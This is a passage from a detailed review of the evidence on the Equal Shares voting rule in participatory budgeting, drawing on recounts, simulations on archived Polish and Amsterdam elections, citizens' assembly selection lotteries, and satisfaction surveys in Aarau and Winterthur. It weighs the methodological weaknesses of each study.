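All these recounts come from people with a stake in the rule or in a vote that used it. The rule's inventors helped to produce the Wieliczka analysis, and the Aarau and Świecie results appear on the rule's own website. Pournaras and colleagues are the closest to outsiders. They helped to design Aarau's process but not the rule itself, though one of them, Joshua Yang, later extended it for Winterthur. The arithmetic is of little concern, because Wieliczka's published vote totals reproduce both averages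 for approved winners almost exactly, though checking the excluded voters requires the individual ballots. The bigger risk is selective reporting. For example, the researchers did not report the money averages for Wieliczka.

### Ballots and proposals held fixed

The main objection to these recounts is that people cast their ballots and wrote their proposals for an election under Equal Shares. They might have voted or proposed differently under the greedy rule.

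Voters have different incentives under the two rules. Under Equal Shares, supporting a winner uses up part of a voter's share of the budget. Someone who wants both the nature trail and the green area, and is confident that the green area will win anyway, has a reason to leave it off the ballot and save their share for the trail. They have no such reason under the greedy rule, which doesn't give voters shares. If many Equal Shares voters do this, a greedy recount uses ballots that understate support for the popular projects.

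Cities also design the ballot to suit the counting rule. Świecie, for example, required voters to make at least three choices, which a city planning to use the greedy rule would have had less reason to do.

Changing the rule probably affects what people propose more than how they vote. Under the greedy rule, an expensive project needs no more votes than a cheap one, as long as it fits the budget, so proposers have little reason to keep projects small. Under Equal Shares, more expensive projects need more votes. *Advice for project proposers*, which cities can pass on to residents, gives a rule of thumb that a project costing 10 percent of the budget needs votes from at least 10 percent of voters. The completion step can make this threshold much lower. In Wieliczka, 320 votes, or under 5 percent, were enough to give such a project a chance. Aarau had stressed the advantage of cheap projects,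 so the greedy recount there used projects that people had drawn up with Equal Shares in mind.

It isn't clear which rule this favours. The greedy rule can fund more projects when the ballot is full of modest ones, and in that case the recounts understate the advantage of Equal Shares. But a city that uses the greedy rule can add safeguards, such as Zurich's separate area budgets and its cap on project costs. The recounts compare Equal Shares with a greedy count across the whole municipality, which is a weak baseline, particularly for geographic spread. A separate budget for the south of Wieliczka would have fixed the most visible problem.

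Wieliczka also suited Equal Shares because no project there cost more than a tenth of the budget. *Bounded Overspending* reports no evident paradoxes in elections where every project costs less than 30 percent of the budget. With larger projects, Equal Shares can fail badly, as in the Helenka district of Zabrze, where it would have left 97 percent of voters with nothing.

Defenders of the recount can reply that it holds the votes fixed so that only the rule can explain the different winners. The 18 and 28 percent in Wieliczka also have no sampling error, because they are exact counts for everyone who voted, apart from rounding. Allowing for changed behaviour would require guessing how thousands of people would have voted in an election that never took place.

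This reply supports the narrow claim that, on the ballots cast in Wieliczka, Equal Shares left fewer voters without a funded project they had voted for. It is less convincing as evidence for what matters to a council, that residents end up better represented if the town announces Equal Shares at the start. That follows only if votes and proposals would be roughly the same under both rules. This is fairly plausible for the votes in Wieliczka, where the rule was new and half the voters chose a single project, which gives little sign of strategic voting. The assumption will weaken in later rounds, as proposers learn what wins and voters learn how supporting a project uses up their share of the budget.

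The complaint that these measures are circular is only partly right. The inventors of Equal Shares designed it to spread influence and then score it on how widely influence is spread, but its mathematical guarantee covers sufficiently large groups of like-minded voters. It doesn't promise that fewer individuals will end up with none of their chosen projects funded, and in Helenka Equal Shares would have left far more voters in that position. It could therefore have failed the test of excluded voters in Wieliczka, but it passed by a wide margin. The number of approved winners is an easier test, since almost any rule that favours cheap projects will do well on it.

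Researchers can check whether changed behaviour is distorting these results by applying Equal Shares to ballots from cities that used the greedy rule, where voters and proposers had no reason to adapt to Equal Shares. If Equal Shares still leaves fewer people with none of the projects they voted for, its advantage in Wieliczka is unlikely to come from the way people there voted.

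## Simulations on archived elections and citizens' assembly pools

Most participatory budgets use the greedy rule, so researchers have many old ballots they can recount under Equal Shares. For citizens' assemblies, they can run a different selection algorithm on an existing pool of volunteers. They can also create simulated voters, set their preferences, and check whether a rule satisfies those preferences.

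### Seven Polish cities

The main source of old ballots is Pabulib, an open archive. In *Participatory Budgeting* (2023), Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues describe the archive, which then held more than 650 elections, and recount ballots from seven large Polish cities. The paper's eight authors include the three inventors of Equal Shares.

They tested each rule under two assumptions about what a funded project is worth to its supporters. If a project's value is proportional to its cost, the greedy rule sorts projects by votes, as most cities do, and Equal Shares picks the project with the highest effective vote count, as in Wieliczka. If every project is worth the same, the greedy rule sorts projects by votes per złoty, and Equal Shares picks the project with the lowest price per supporter.

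When projects are valued by their cost, Equal Shares does much better than the greedy rule on most measures. With all of Warsaw's projects competing for a single budget, it excludes 6 percent of voters, against 16 percent under the greedy rule, and the average voter gets 43 percent more of their chosen projects. It spends 13 percent less money on the average voter's chosen projects, the largest such fall in the study. Even when measured by money, however, the share of voters who do better under Equal Shares exceeds the share who do worse by 17 percentage points on average, because the greedy rule's higher total comes from spending a lot on some voters' projects and little on others'.

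Warsaw has separate budgets for its districts and another for citywide projects, rather than a single citywide election, so the 16 percent is not the city's current rate of exclusion. Faliszewski and colleagues argue that this division itself does harm. In 2021, a citywide proposal to put new plants along Modlińska Street lost, while a district proposal for new pavement on the same street won. The plants were cheaper, at PLN 435,000 against PLN 630,000, and received six times as many votes overall and more than twice as many among the district's voters.

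The study also compares Equal Shares with a stronger baseline than the Wieliczka recount used, the greedy rule with separate district budgets. In Warsaw, spending on a district's voters differed from a proportional amount by 41 percent on average under this rule, and by 20 percent under citywide Equal Shares. "Proportional" here means in proportion to the number of voters, so a city that sets district budgets by population will score badly if turnout varies between districts, even when it divides the money exactly as it intended.

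When the researchers treat every project as equally valuable, the two rules perform almost the same. Equal Shares excludes slightly fewer voters, and the greedy rule gives the average voter slightly more. So a city could probably reduce exclusion a good deal just by dividing each project's votes by its cost, which is much easier to explain than Equal Shares. It would lose the guarantee for large, like-minded groups, and expensive projects would be less likely to win. Still, any evaluation should include this simple alternative, and the recounts in Wieliczka, Świecie and Aarau did not.

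The completion step matters as much here as it did in Wieliczka. Without one, Equal Shares spent only 32 percent of the money in the pooled Polish elections. Maly, Rey and colleagues also left the step out in *Fairness in Participatory Budgeting via Equality of Resources* (2022), which used about 350 archived elections. They divided the cost of each funded project equally among its supporters, added up the amounts for each voter, and compared each total with an equal portion of the budget. The greedy rule did extremely well on a measure that gives credit for any spending up to that equal portion. Maly and colleagues think this is most likely because the greedy rule spent about 90 percent of the budget, while Equal Shares spent about 40 percent.

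They also calculated the best result any rule could have achieved. In small elections the best outcome gave voters on average about 45 percent of their equal portion, and in larger ones about 75 percent. Only one election, with three projects and 198 voters, could have given everyone their full portion. Projects can't be divided and voters' tastes overlap unevenly, so a rule that falls well short of equality may still be close to the best available.

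### Thirty-five elections in Amsterdam

*An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023) is a more independent test, because it was a master's student project that none of the inventors of Equal Shares supervised. Amsterdam's districts and neighbourhoods used a version of the greedy rule between 2019 and 2022. Nelissen obtained data on 43 of their elections, dropped those with missing data, fewer than 100 voters or fewer than ten projects, and recounted the remaining 35. The median election had 3,218 votes, 34 projects and a budget of €250,000.

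Equal Shares moved 17 or 21 percent of the money to different projects, depending on the completion step. The share of voters with none of their choices funded fell from 6 percent to 3 or 4 percent. Because that share was already small, only about 70 more people in a typical election would have seen one of their choices funded. Equal Shares also spread the benefits more evenly among voters.

However, total satisfaction fell slightly. Nelissen measures it by the money spent on projects each voter had chosen, and concludes that a minority of poorly served voters gained while a better-served majority lost. This differs from the Polish result, where more voters gained than lost on the same measure, perhaps because the Polish figure pools whole cities while Amsterdam's elections covered much smaller areas. A council that cares about how many residents prefer the new outcome can't assume the Polish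 figure will apply to it.

Nelissen looked closely at the three elections in which switching rules had the worst, median and best effects on equality and the balance between project types.

| Election | Funded only by the greedy rule | Funded only by Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Diamantbuurt, 2021 (worst) | 1 project, €29,000 | 2 projects, €28,250 |
| Noord Oost, 2022 (median) | 1 project, €59,000 | 11 projects, €57,781 |
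| Geuzenveld Slotermeer, 2022 (best) | 2 projects, €147,000 | 14 projects, €147,260 |

In Geuzenveld Slotermeer, the greedy rule chose a set of fountains and a playground renovation. Equal Shares would have replaced them with fourteen projects, including a greenhouse, karaoke, sports lessons for women and a programme for lonely older people. This list is more varied, but somebody would have had to organise all fourteen projects, and recounting the votes cannot show whether they would have managed it.

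Fifteen of the elections had project categories such as greenery or youth activities. Nelissen compared each category's share of the money with its share of the ballots. The match was slightly closer under Equal Shares, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only fifteen elections, the test could easily have missed a real but modest improvement.

Faliszewski and colleagues found a clearer improvement in Warsaw, where Equal Shares would have brought spending by category closer to the votes in 93 percent of districts. In Bielany district in 2020, education projects received 33 percent of the votes. The greedy rule gave them 5 percent of the money, and Equal Shares would have given them 26 percent.

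However, the two studies measure a category's share of the ballots differently. If a voter chooses a €50,000 playground and a €500 bench, the Warsaw method assigns half of the voter's support to each project's category, while Nelissen's assigns 99 percent to the playground's category because the playground accounts for 99 percent of the cost. A rule that funds many small projects tends to match the Warsaw shares more easily.

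### Which kinds of project win

If Equal Shares replaces large projects with small ones, a city may get more of some services and less of others. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2024) examined this in the 345 Pabulib elections with labels for each project's subject and intended beneficiaries.

Under Equal Shares, public space lost an average of 7 percentage points of the spending, urban greenery lost 6 and public transit lost 5, while education, culture and welfare gained. Results varied widely between elections, and greenery lost money in only 36 percent of them. Maharjan and colleagues warn that cities may struggle to fund costly infrastructure for sustainability, and suggest splitting it into local projects, such as short extensions to a bike lane network.

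The greedy rule itself favoured some categories. It funded greenery, environmental protection and public space more heavily than their share of the proposals, and welfare less heavily. Equal Shares reduced those imbalances but gave culture and education more than their proportional number of winners. These comparisons use the mix of proposals as the standard, whereas the Amsterdam and Warsaw studies used the mix of votes. If residents submit dozens of education projects that few people want, a rule can underfund education relative to its share of proposals while treating it fairly relative to its share of votes.

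A type of project can also receive a smaller share of the spending while more of its proposals win. Among the cheapest quarter of projects, greenery's share of the spending fell by 5 percentage points under Equal Shares, but the share of greenery proposals that won rose by 4 points. More cheap greenery projects were funded, but the number of other cheap projects funded grew faster.

Equal Shares funded a larger share of the projects meant for particular groups of people, but mostly because it funded about twice as many projects of every kind. It funded 62 percent of the projects meant to benefit disabled people, against 28 percent under the greedy rule, and 67 percent of those for adults in general, up from 35 percent. These percentages also count a small workshop the same as a lift in a public building.

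This study measures a proposal's "impact" by the labels attached to it. Maharjan and colleagues acknowledge this by calling it anticipated impact, but they have no evidence on whether welfare projects improved anyone's welfare. The study also defines "novelty" narrowly. A winning project counts as novel if the other rule would not have funded it, even if the city has built similar projects before. Equal Shares funds more projects, so it has more chances to score well on novelty.

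They also describe some of their evidence as causal. This evidence comes from a statistical model that uses the types and costs of the winning projects to predict how much of the budget each rule spends. The model fits well, but nobody assigned types or costs at random, so it describes patterns in the winners and doesn't isolate what caused them.

All 345 elections used the greedy rule, and proposals might change under Equal Shares, so Maharjan and colleagues also examined Wieliczka and Aarau, which used Equal Shares. Public space and greenery did better in Wieliczka than the archived elections had suggested, but the vote there was restricted to environmental projects, so this is weak evidence that proposers had adapted. In Aarau, education lost 8 percentage points of the spending, although the archived elections had suggested a gain of about 10. Two elections are too few to establish a new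 pattern, but they show that the archive's averages are a poor forecast for any one town.

### Aarau and 38 earlier elections

Pournaras and colleagues also compare Aarau with 38 matched past elections. This has an advantage over a recount because voters could adapt to the rule their town actually used, which was Equal Shares in Aarau and the greedy rule elsewhere. But the towns also differ in other ways, including their ballots.

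Ballot formats in the Pabulib archive vary widely. Warsaw's voters can tick up to 15 local and 10 citywide projects. In Kraków they give three, two and one points to three different projects, while in Wrocław and Zabrze they choose one local and one citywide project. Pournaras explains that Aarau required voters to choose at least three projects to stop them from putting all ten points on one. They could still split the points 8, 1 and 1, but few split them so unevenly.

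These differences can greatly change a representation score, even when a voter's tastes and the town's new projects stay the same. Suppose a voter likes three projects and only their favourite wins.

| Ballot | Representation score |
|---|---|
| One tick | 100% |
| Three ticks | 33% |
| 3, 2 and 1 points | 50% |
| Ten points, split 8, 1 and 1 | 80% |
| Ten points, split 4, 3 and 3 | 40% |

As in Świecie, scores also depend on the share of projects a city can fund. Random ballots would have scored 52 percent on average in Aarau, which funded 17 of 33 projects, but 25 percent in a town that funded 10 of 40. A fair comparison would use elections with the same ballot format and subtract the score that random voting would produce. Matching elections by size or budget doesn't correct for differences in ballot format or in the share of projects funded.

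Researchers can partly check the effect of the ballot format by simplifying ballots after the vote. Faliszewski and colleagues took point-based ballots from four Polish cities, turned every positive score into a tick, and counted again. Projects worth 78 to 87 percent of the original spending won again under Equal Shares, compared with 26 to 56 percent under the greedy rule. This counts in favour of Equal Shares, since its outcome depends less on how a city records preferences. But the test keeps each voter's original selection of projects, and someone limited to three projects in Kraków might have ticked twelve if the ballot had allowed it.

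### Drawing an assembly from real volunteers

In Flanigan and Volić's model of citizens' assembly selection, each quota sets a minimum and a maximum number of seats for a group, such as women or people from the south. A panel is allowed if it has the right size and meets every quota. A volunteer's selection probability is the sum of the probabilities of the allowed panels that include them.

The selection method matters even in a small pool. Suppose 20 people volunteer for two seats, and the quotas require one woman and one man, one of them under 40 and the other older. The only allowed pairs are a younger woman with an older man, or an older woman with a younger man. If an organiser draws two names at random and redraws until the pair meets the quotas, each of the 82 allowed pairs is equally likely, but 81 of them consist of a younger woman and an older man.

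| Group | Volunteers | Chance for each, with redraws | Chance for each, with adjusted odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 9 | 11% | 10% |
| Older men | 9 | 11% | 10% |
| Older women | 1 | 1.2% | 10% |
| Younger men | 1 | 1.2% | 10% |

The final column comes from giving the unusual pair a one in ten chance and dividing the other nine-tenths equally among the remaining 81 pairs. Every volunteer then has the same chance of being chosen, and the quotas still hold.

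Real pools have far too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm that Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021 starts with a few allowed panels. It finds the fairest lottery over them, meaning the one that makes the lowest selection probabilities as high as possible. It then searches for another panel that would improve the lottery, adds it, and recalculates. It repeats this until no remaining panel would help, at which point the lottery is provably the best available.

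The new algorithm is guaranteed to give the volunteer least likely to be selected at least as good a chance as any other method would with the same pool and quotas. Testing it against an earlier method on real pools is useful for measuring how much it improves that chance. In the example, the lowest chance rises about eightfold. If the volunteers already resemble the population, there may be almost nothing to gain.

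Replaying an assembly draw with a different algorithm is more reliable than replaying a budget vote, because the original algorithm is less likely to have affected the data. People volunteer before the draw, and few of them are likely to know or care which algorithm the organiser will use. Researchers can also calculate each volunteer's exact chance of being selected under each algorithm.

The exception is that volunteers can lie about themselves. In the earlier pool of eighty graduates and twenty non-graduates, with ten seats for each group, a graduate has a 12.5 percent chance of selection. A graduate who claims not to have a degree becomes one of 21 people competing for ten seats, which raises their chance to 48 percent. Flanigan and Volić report that limiting the inequality between volunteers' chances is essential to preventing this manipulation. Raising the lowest chance is not quite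 enough, because a dishonest volunteer will imitate whichever group has the highest. In this example the quotas themselves create the inequality, so the organiser would have to check qualifications or relax the quotas.

People also drop out after the draw, which can leave a panel short of the kind of person who was hard to recruit. Flanigan and Volić describe a 2025 method by Assos, Baharav and colleagues that chooses the replacements together with the panel. It generates many scenarios for who might leave and looks for replacements that would repair the quotas well across them. The method depends on reasonable estimates of who is likely to drop out. It also can't find people who never volunteered, so if the only older woman in the small example withdraws, nobody can take her place beside the younger man.

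Each person's chance of selection doesn't show who is likely to serve together. In the adjusted lottery above, the older woman and the younger man always do. On a larger panel, a lottery that uses only a few combinations could repeatedly put the same people together. Other researchers have since developed a method that makes the choice of panel as random as possible while controlling each person's chances. Another method converts the lottery into a published list of equally likely panels, so that an organiser can draw one in public. The conversion changes anyone's chances by no more than a proven limit.

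These methods all improve how panel members are selected, but they don't measure what the assembly does afterwards. A panel chosen with perfectly equal chances can still write poor recommendations, or good ones that the public rejects. The chances are also equal only among people who volunteered, so someone who ignored the invitation because they work nights can't be selected, whichever algorithm is used.

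### Invented voters

Archived ballots show what people voted for, but not whether the projects were good. *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting* (Han, Ivaniuk and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses invented projects and voters. Each project has a hidden quality. Each voter forms a good or bad impression of each project, is more likely to form a good impression if the project is good, and votes for every project that made a good impression. The paper then compares the value of the winning projects with that of the best set the budget could have bought.

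When all projects cost the same, large numbers of voters almost always find the best set under most of the rules in the study, including the greedy rule and Equal Shares with a completion step. Unequal costs make this much harder. Suppose a city has €10 to spend and can choose from one project that costs €10 and nine that cost €1 each. Sixty percent of voters approve the big project, and 40 percent approve each small one. The small projects could be worthless, in which case the city should build the big one, or all ten could be equally good but the small ones make a weaker first impression, in which case it should build the nine small ones. The ballots are the same in both cases, so any rule will sometimes choose badly. Han and colleagues prove that when costs can vary without limit, no rule can guarantee much more than half of the best possible value.

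Average results were much better than this worst case. In simulations where the most expensive project could cost five times as much as the cheapest, with 10,000 random elections for each setting, the best of eight rules was Equal Shares with leftover money spent by vote count. This version of Equal Shares buys the projects with the lowest price per supporter first; Wieliczka used a different version. The result surprised Han and colleagues because the inventors of Equal Shares designed it for fairness, not for finding good projects.

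The result depends on the assumption that everyone benefits equally from a good project. The model has no cyclists and drivers with opposing interests, and no southern villages that want their own playground. Cities adopted Equal Shares to handle that kind of disagreement, so the simulation tests it on a different problem. The model also assumes that voters form their impressions independently. In a real town, a misleading newspaper article could give thousands of people the same wrong impression, and adding more voters would not correct it.

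Han and colleagues also assume that people vote truthfully, although they prove that strategic voters almost never would. A single vote changes the result only when projects are nearly tied, so a strategic voter would ask which project is likely to be better given that the vote is so close. The answer can differ from their first impression. In random settings with five equally expensive projects and two winners, a condition necessary for truthful voting to be everyone's best strategy held in 7 out of 1,000 cases. Few residents will reason this way about a small project such as a flower bed, so truthful voting may still describe them fairly well, but a modeller needs evidence about real voters to know whether it does.

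The results of simulated ordinary elections can depend heavily on assumptions about how voters behave. Flanigan and Volić describe simulations, based on a large American survey, that compared two voting rules. One rule elects the candidate who beats every rival head to head, and the other eliminates the last-placed candidate and transfers the votes. The first rule chose moderate candidates more often, but the simulations assumed that everyone voted and ranked every candidate. When later researchers built in more realistic behaviour, such as about 35 percent of voters naming only one candidate, the difference largely disappeared.

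Studies that use real ballots don't have to invent people's choices, but they still have to assume how much voters value each project. Maly and colleagues give the example of Toulouse, where the 2019 ballot included a €390,000 cycling project and a €2,000 birdhouse project, which probably weren't worth the same to their supporters. But value doesn't always follow cost either, since a park may be more expensive than an identical one across town only because the land costs more. In the Polish cities, whether Equal Shares clearly beat the greedy rule or nearly tied with it depended largely on whether projects were assumed to have equal value or value that followed cost. Organisers could ask voters how much they value each project, but Maly and colleagues point out that this would burden voters heavily, and they doubt that one person's answers could be compared with another's.

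## Surveys of satisfaction, fairness and legitimacy

Researchers can use surveys to ask residents about things that ballots don't record, such as whether they are happy with the result and think the vote was fair. But the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, and people who got the result they wanted also tend to think better of the procedure.

### What the questions measure

A resident can be disappointed that a playground lost and still think the vote was fair, or dislike both the result and the procedure and still accept the decision. Acceptance matters most among people who lost, since winners have little reason to resist. Political scientists call the losers' acceptance "losers' consent", and a city needs it whenever it spends money on things some residents voted against.

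Perceived legitimacy covers all of this. Hänggli Fricker, Wellings and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland*, divide it into three parts. Input legitimacy depends on whether people had a chance to take part and express their preferences. Process legitimacy, which they call "throughput", depends on how well and how fairly the decision was made. Output legitimacy depends on the result, and their surveys measure it through satisfaction and acceptance. Typical questions use a scale from 0 to 10:

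| Aspect | Question or statement | Place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | I was able to influence the outcome | Aarau, 2023 | 6.0 |
| Process | How fair was the budget vote? | Ehrendingen, 2020 | 8.7 |
| Output (satisfaction) | I am satisfied with the outcome | Aarau, 2023 | 6.4 |
| Output (acceptance) | I accept the outcome | Aarau, 2023 | 8.4 |

In Aarau, the same people rated acceptance two points higher than satisfaction, and at least half of them gave acceptance the maximum of ten. Asking about acceptance can therefore produce a more impressive figure than asking about satisfaction. Acceptance can also be high without a new voting rule. Ehrendingen, a Swiss municipality that approves its annual budget by simple majority, averaged 9.2 on a similar question in 2020.

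### Aarau before and after the vote

Pournaras and colleagues surveyed Aarau's residents twice. Between January and March 2023, before the vote, 3,592 people answered the entry survey. The exit survey ran from July to September, after the city had announced the winners. About 3,500 people received an invitation to it, and 808 answered. An anonymous code linked each person's answers to their ballot. The researchers could match 505 entry respondents to the vote and 804 to the exit survey, but only 252 to both.

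Those 252 people make up 7 percent of the entry respondents and 15 percent of the voters. They were probably more engaged than most, because half of the entry respondents who voted also completed the exit survey, compared with 18 percent of those who didn't vote.

The share of respondents who preferred Equal Shares to the greedy rule rose from 54 percent before the vote to 80 percent afterwards, and the share who found Equal Shares fairer rose from 45 to 89 percent. The same people answered both times, so the increases can't simply come from sceptics dropping out.

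However, the questions changed between the surveys. In the entry survey, respondents saw an invented vote by five people on five projects, with a budget of CHF 50,000. They ranked three counting methods, labelled "most votes", "most of the budget" and "satisfy most voters". The last label, presumably for Equal Shares, sounds like a recommendation. In the exit survey, they saw three lists of winners calculated from Aarau's real ballots and chose the outcome they preferred and the one they found fairest. They then read explanations of the methods and chose again.

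One of the three lists in the exit survey came from the greedy rule and the other two from Equal Shares with different completion steps. If the 80 percent includes everyone who chose either version of Equal Shares, a person choosing at random had a two in three chance of counting as a supporter. The 89 percent for fairness is well above two thirds, but the rise from the entry survey partly reflects a different set of options.

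By the time of the exit survey, Equal Shares had produced the official result and residents had started work on the winning projects, so choosing the greedy list meant choosing an outcome in which at least ten of those projects would have received nothing. The researchers and the city had also spent months explaining Equal Shares. After the vote they published maps comparing the two rules, partly to show that Equal Shares spread projects more fairly across the districts. Some respondents may have changed their minds because of this campaign rather than the vote.

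Pournaras and colleagues also report surprisingly high p-values (the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed arising by chance), 0.0034 for preference and 0.028 for fairness. If all 252 people had answered both fairness questions, a rise from 45 to 89 percent would have a p-value far below one in a million. The tests probably used far fewer people or compared averages across subgroups, so the results are less certain than a sample of 252 would suggest.

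Support was much lower on another question in the exit survey, with only 41 percent of the voters (104 of 252) saying it was fair that some projects with more votes don't get funded. Fifty-six percent said they understood why this happens, and 53 percent said they understood how Equal Shares calculates the winners.

These answers are consistent with the 89 percent. Someone can think a list of seventeen projects is fairer than a list of seven while disliking the principle that a popular project can lose to a less popular one. Some of the remaining 59 percent may have answered near the middle of the scale rather than calling the principle unfair. But the 41 percent is more relevant to a council preparing for complaints from supporters of a popular losing project, because those complaints will be about this principle.

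### Explanations and losing voters

Explaining the methods added only about 5 percent to the shift towards Equal Shares, for both preference and fairness. Pournaras and colleagues conclude that seeing the results is enough to persuade people, which would help cities that find the rule hard to explain.

However, respondents always saw the results first, so the 5 percent is what an explanation adds for people who have already compared the outcomes. Many had also seen the city's earlier explanations. A council that announces Equal Shares before its first vote has no local results to show, so it will have to rely on an explanation or on examples from other towns. In Aarau, people who preferred the greedy rule still found Equal Shares complicated after reading about it.

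The project "Wild bees' paradise" was the third most popular, chosen by 34 percent of voters, and lost only because the city used Equal Shares. Its supporters still preferred Equal Shares and found it fairer. Pournaras and colleagues also report a shift towards Equal Shares among people who did not accept the outcome.

Supporters of the bee project lost it for the sake of a broader result, but most of them probably still saw another project they voted for get funded. Every voter had to choose at least three projects, and more than half of the projects on the ballot won. A supporter of the bee project who picked two others at random would have had a 79 percent chance of seeing at least one of them funded.

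The researchers also tested 24 combinations of winning or losing and being satisfied or dissatisfied, using several definitions of each. Some definitions take the top and bottom quarters of the sample, so if representation and satisfaction were unrelated, only about 16 of the 252 people would be in the bottom quarter on both. The results differed between these small groups. More people moved towards the greedy rule in some of them, including some groups of satisfied voters and some of dissatisfied losers.

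### The claim of causal evidence

Pournaras and colleagues say they provide "profound causal evidence" that citizens prefer proportional voting methods. In a later article, Pournaras describes the approach as grounded in causal inference and contrasts it with studies that risk finding spurious correlations. The causal claims are that experience of Equal Shares changed people's minds and that certain democratic values explain whose minds changed.

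Testing the effect of experience would require a control group of residents who went through the same process with a greedy count. Aarau had no such group, because everyone voted in the same election under Equal Shares. The closest substitutes were respondents' own earlier answers and the greedy result, which the researchers calculated from the same ballots and showed alongside the actual result.

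In the second comparison, respondents judged two realistic ways of spending the same money in their own town, and most chose the Equal Shares outcome. This supports the claim that they preferred that list of projects. It doesn't show how much of the change since the entry survey came from using the rule, because the questions, the options and the amount of publicity had also changed.

Pournaras and colleagues also call their division of voters into winners and losers, satisfied and dissatisfied, a "full factorial design". In an experiment with that design, researchers assign people to every combination of conditions. Here the groups depended on how people had voted and how they answered the exit survey, so the groups may have differed in many other ways from the start.

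To study democratic values, the researchers trained a model to predict each person's change of view from personal traits, such as altruism, trust and willingness to compromise. For the preferred method, the model was right 86 percent of the time. They removed one trait at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. They also used SHAP, a technique that divides each prediction into contributions from each trait.

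Both techniques show what the model relies on, which may not be what causes the outcome it predicts. Suppose older residents are more willing to compromise, and they also like Equal Shares because it funds more activities for older people. A model without information on age would use willingness to compromise as a substitute for age, so that trait would look important. But persuading younger residents to compromise more would not make them like Equal Shares.

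The way the researchers measured these traits is another problem. They based "compromising" on an entry question that asked people to imagine voting for two projects and losing both, and then to rank the counting methods by how far each would make them accept the result. That ranking is already an opinion about the counting methods, so it is unsurprising that it helps predict which one a person prefers. "Altruistic" came from a question about how important it was that projects benefit the respondent personally. Satisfaction came from the exit survey, so it could be a result of the vote or of the person's view of the counting method.

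No single trait mattered much to the predictions. When the model predicted changes in the preferred method, removing the most important trait lowered its score by less than 5 points. The more dramatic conclusions were also based on small groups. Pournaras and colleagues describe switching to the greedy rule as largely a "backlash" against democratic values, but if 80 percent of the 252 people preferred Equal Shares after the vote, at most about 50 can have switched.

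A simpler explanation in the same analysis is that many of the people who switched may just have preferred the rule that funded more of what they wanted. Those who switched to the greedy rule tended to be dissatisfied, poorly represented in the result and supporters of the losing bee project, while those who switched to Equal Shares tended to be well represented.

### The Kultur Komitee in Winterthur

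The Kultur Komitee, a residents' committee, divided CHF 378,901 among cultural projects in Winterthur in 2025. The foundation that provided the money invited 250 residents drawn by lot, of whom 42 agreed to join and 38 stayed. Members first discussed the 121 proposals in groups devoted to aims such as supporting newcomers, and each group distributed points. Members then distributed points individually, and the extended version of Equal Shares combined both sets of points.

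Yang and Scheurer surveyed the members afterwards. Of the 36 who attended the decision day, 32 answered, a far higher response rate than in Aarau. Twenty-two were satisfied with their opportunities to take part in selecting projects and eight were rather satisfied, together 94 percent of respondents, while two were rather dissatisfied.

This question concerns participation rather than the voting rule. Members had met several times, discussed proposals in small groups and received CHF 500 each for their work. Any of this could have made them feel involved, and a committee that counted the same points with the greedy rule might have been just as satisfied.

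The committee also helped to set the rule by voting, before the decision day, on how much of the budget should follow the groups' points rather than individual members' points. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent and averaged almost exactly 50, so the organisers chose an even split. In the survey afterwards, members wanted the groups' share to be 48 percent on average, whether or not they felt that the groups had had more influence than individuals. They were still content with their decision after seeing it used, which is a reasonable sign that letting people choose such a setting can work.

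When Yang and Scheurer asked whether the algorithm had affected their choices, 10 members said it had, 7 gave mixed or uncertain answers and 15 said it hadn't. One was relieved not to have to make everything fair on their own. Others became more strategic. One stopped giving individual points to favourite projects, another left out projects that the groups had already strongly supported, and a third ignored those with no chance. Recounts can't account for this kind of adaptation. However, Winterthur's members had seen the groups' points before casting their own, which few voters in a city election could do.

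Several members approved of the rule without understanding it. One didn't quite follow the method but was glad that it somehow took everything into account. Another thought that some colleagues had distributed points arbitrarily because they didn't realise that smaller projects needed fewer of them. The organisers had to explain the result quickly at the end of a long day. Yang and Scheurer argue that trust in the principle can matter as much as detailed understanding. That may be true for running a committee smoothly, but people who trust a rule they don't understand might trust a different rule from the same organisers just as much. Their approval is therefore weak evidence for Equal Shares in particular.

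Two members differed in how much their opinion of the process depended on its results. One said the process had proved effective because the projects they voted for had received money. The other had clearly been in the minority but was still quite satisfied, and said their ego wasn't so attached to the final decision.

Members' decisions in 2024 may be more informative than what they said in 2025. Equal Shares allocated half of that year's budget, CHF 190,000, to 17 projects, and members could then review the list. They made one small change to a project's budget and approved the rest. They had a real opportunity to object, although the result was easy to accept because they could still distribute the other half through discussion.

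### Four Swiss studies

Hänggli Fricker and colleagues combine the Aarau survey with three other studies. In Ehrendingen, 245 residents answered questions about the annual budget vote in 2020, and 83 in 2021. In Fribourg, 90 students read short scenarios about a municipality choosing between projects. In Zurich, 180 students took part in an experiment. According to *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), early results from that experiment helped Aarau choose its ballot and counting rule.

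To test whether people judge input, process and output separately, the researchers used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. In Fribourg and Ehrendingen all the questions formed a single group, so someone who considered the process fair was also likely to report having influence and accepting the result. In Aarau the questions about process formed a separate group from those about input and output. Hänggli Fricker and colleagues conclude that people think more actively about the process when a city tries something new, and that Equal Shares shifts attention towards procedural fairness.

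The different questions in Aarau could explain this pattern. In Fribourg and Ehrendingen, the process questions were directly about fairness. In Aarau, the two "process" statements were that the budget should have gone to fewer, more expensive projects and that the winning projects were too similar. Both are about the result. Both are also critical, while the other four statements are favourable. People who are happy with a vote will agree with the favourable statements and disagree with the critical ones, which can produce separate groups of answers even when people hold only one overall opinion.

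Average agreement with the first statement was 3.8 out of 10, so respondents leaned towards funding many small projects, which fits their choice of the Equal Shares list. But the answers came from 343 people, at least 91 of whom had not voted, so they don't represent voters alone.

In Ehrendingen's 2020 survey, 192 respondents had voted for the winning side and 23 had not. The winners gave the fairness of the vote a median rating of 9, and the losers gave it 3. In 2021 the medians were 9 and 7. Within each year, both groups had taken part in the same vote under the same rule, so the rule cannot explain the difference between them. Losing may have made the vote seem unfair, or residents who already distrusted the municipality may have been more likely both to oppose the budget and to call the vote unfair.

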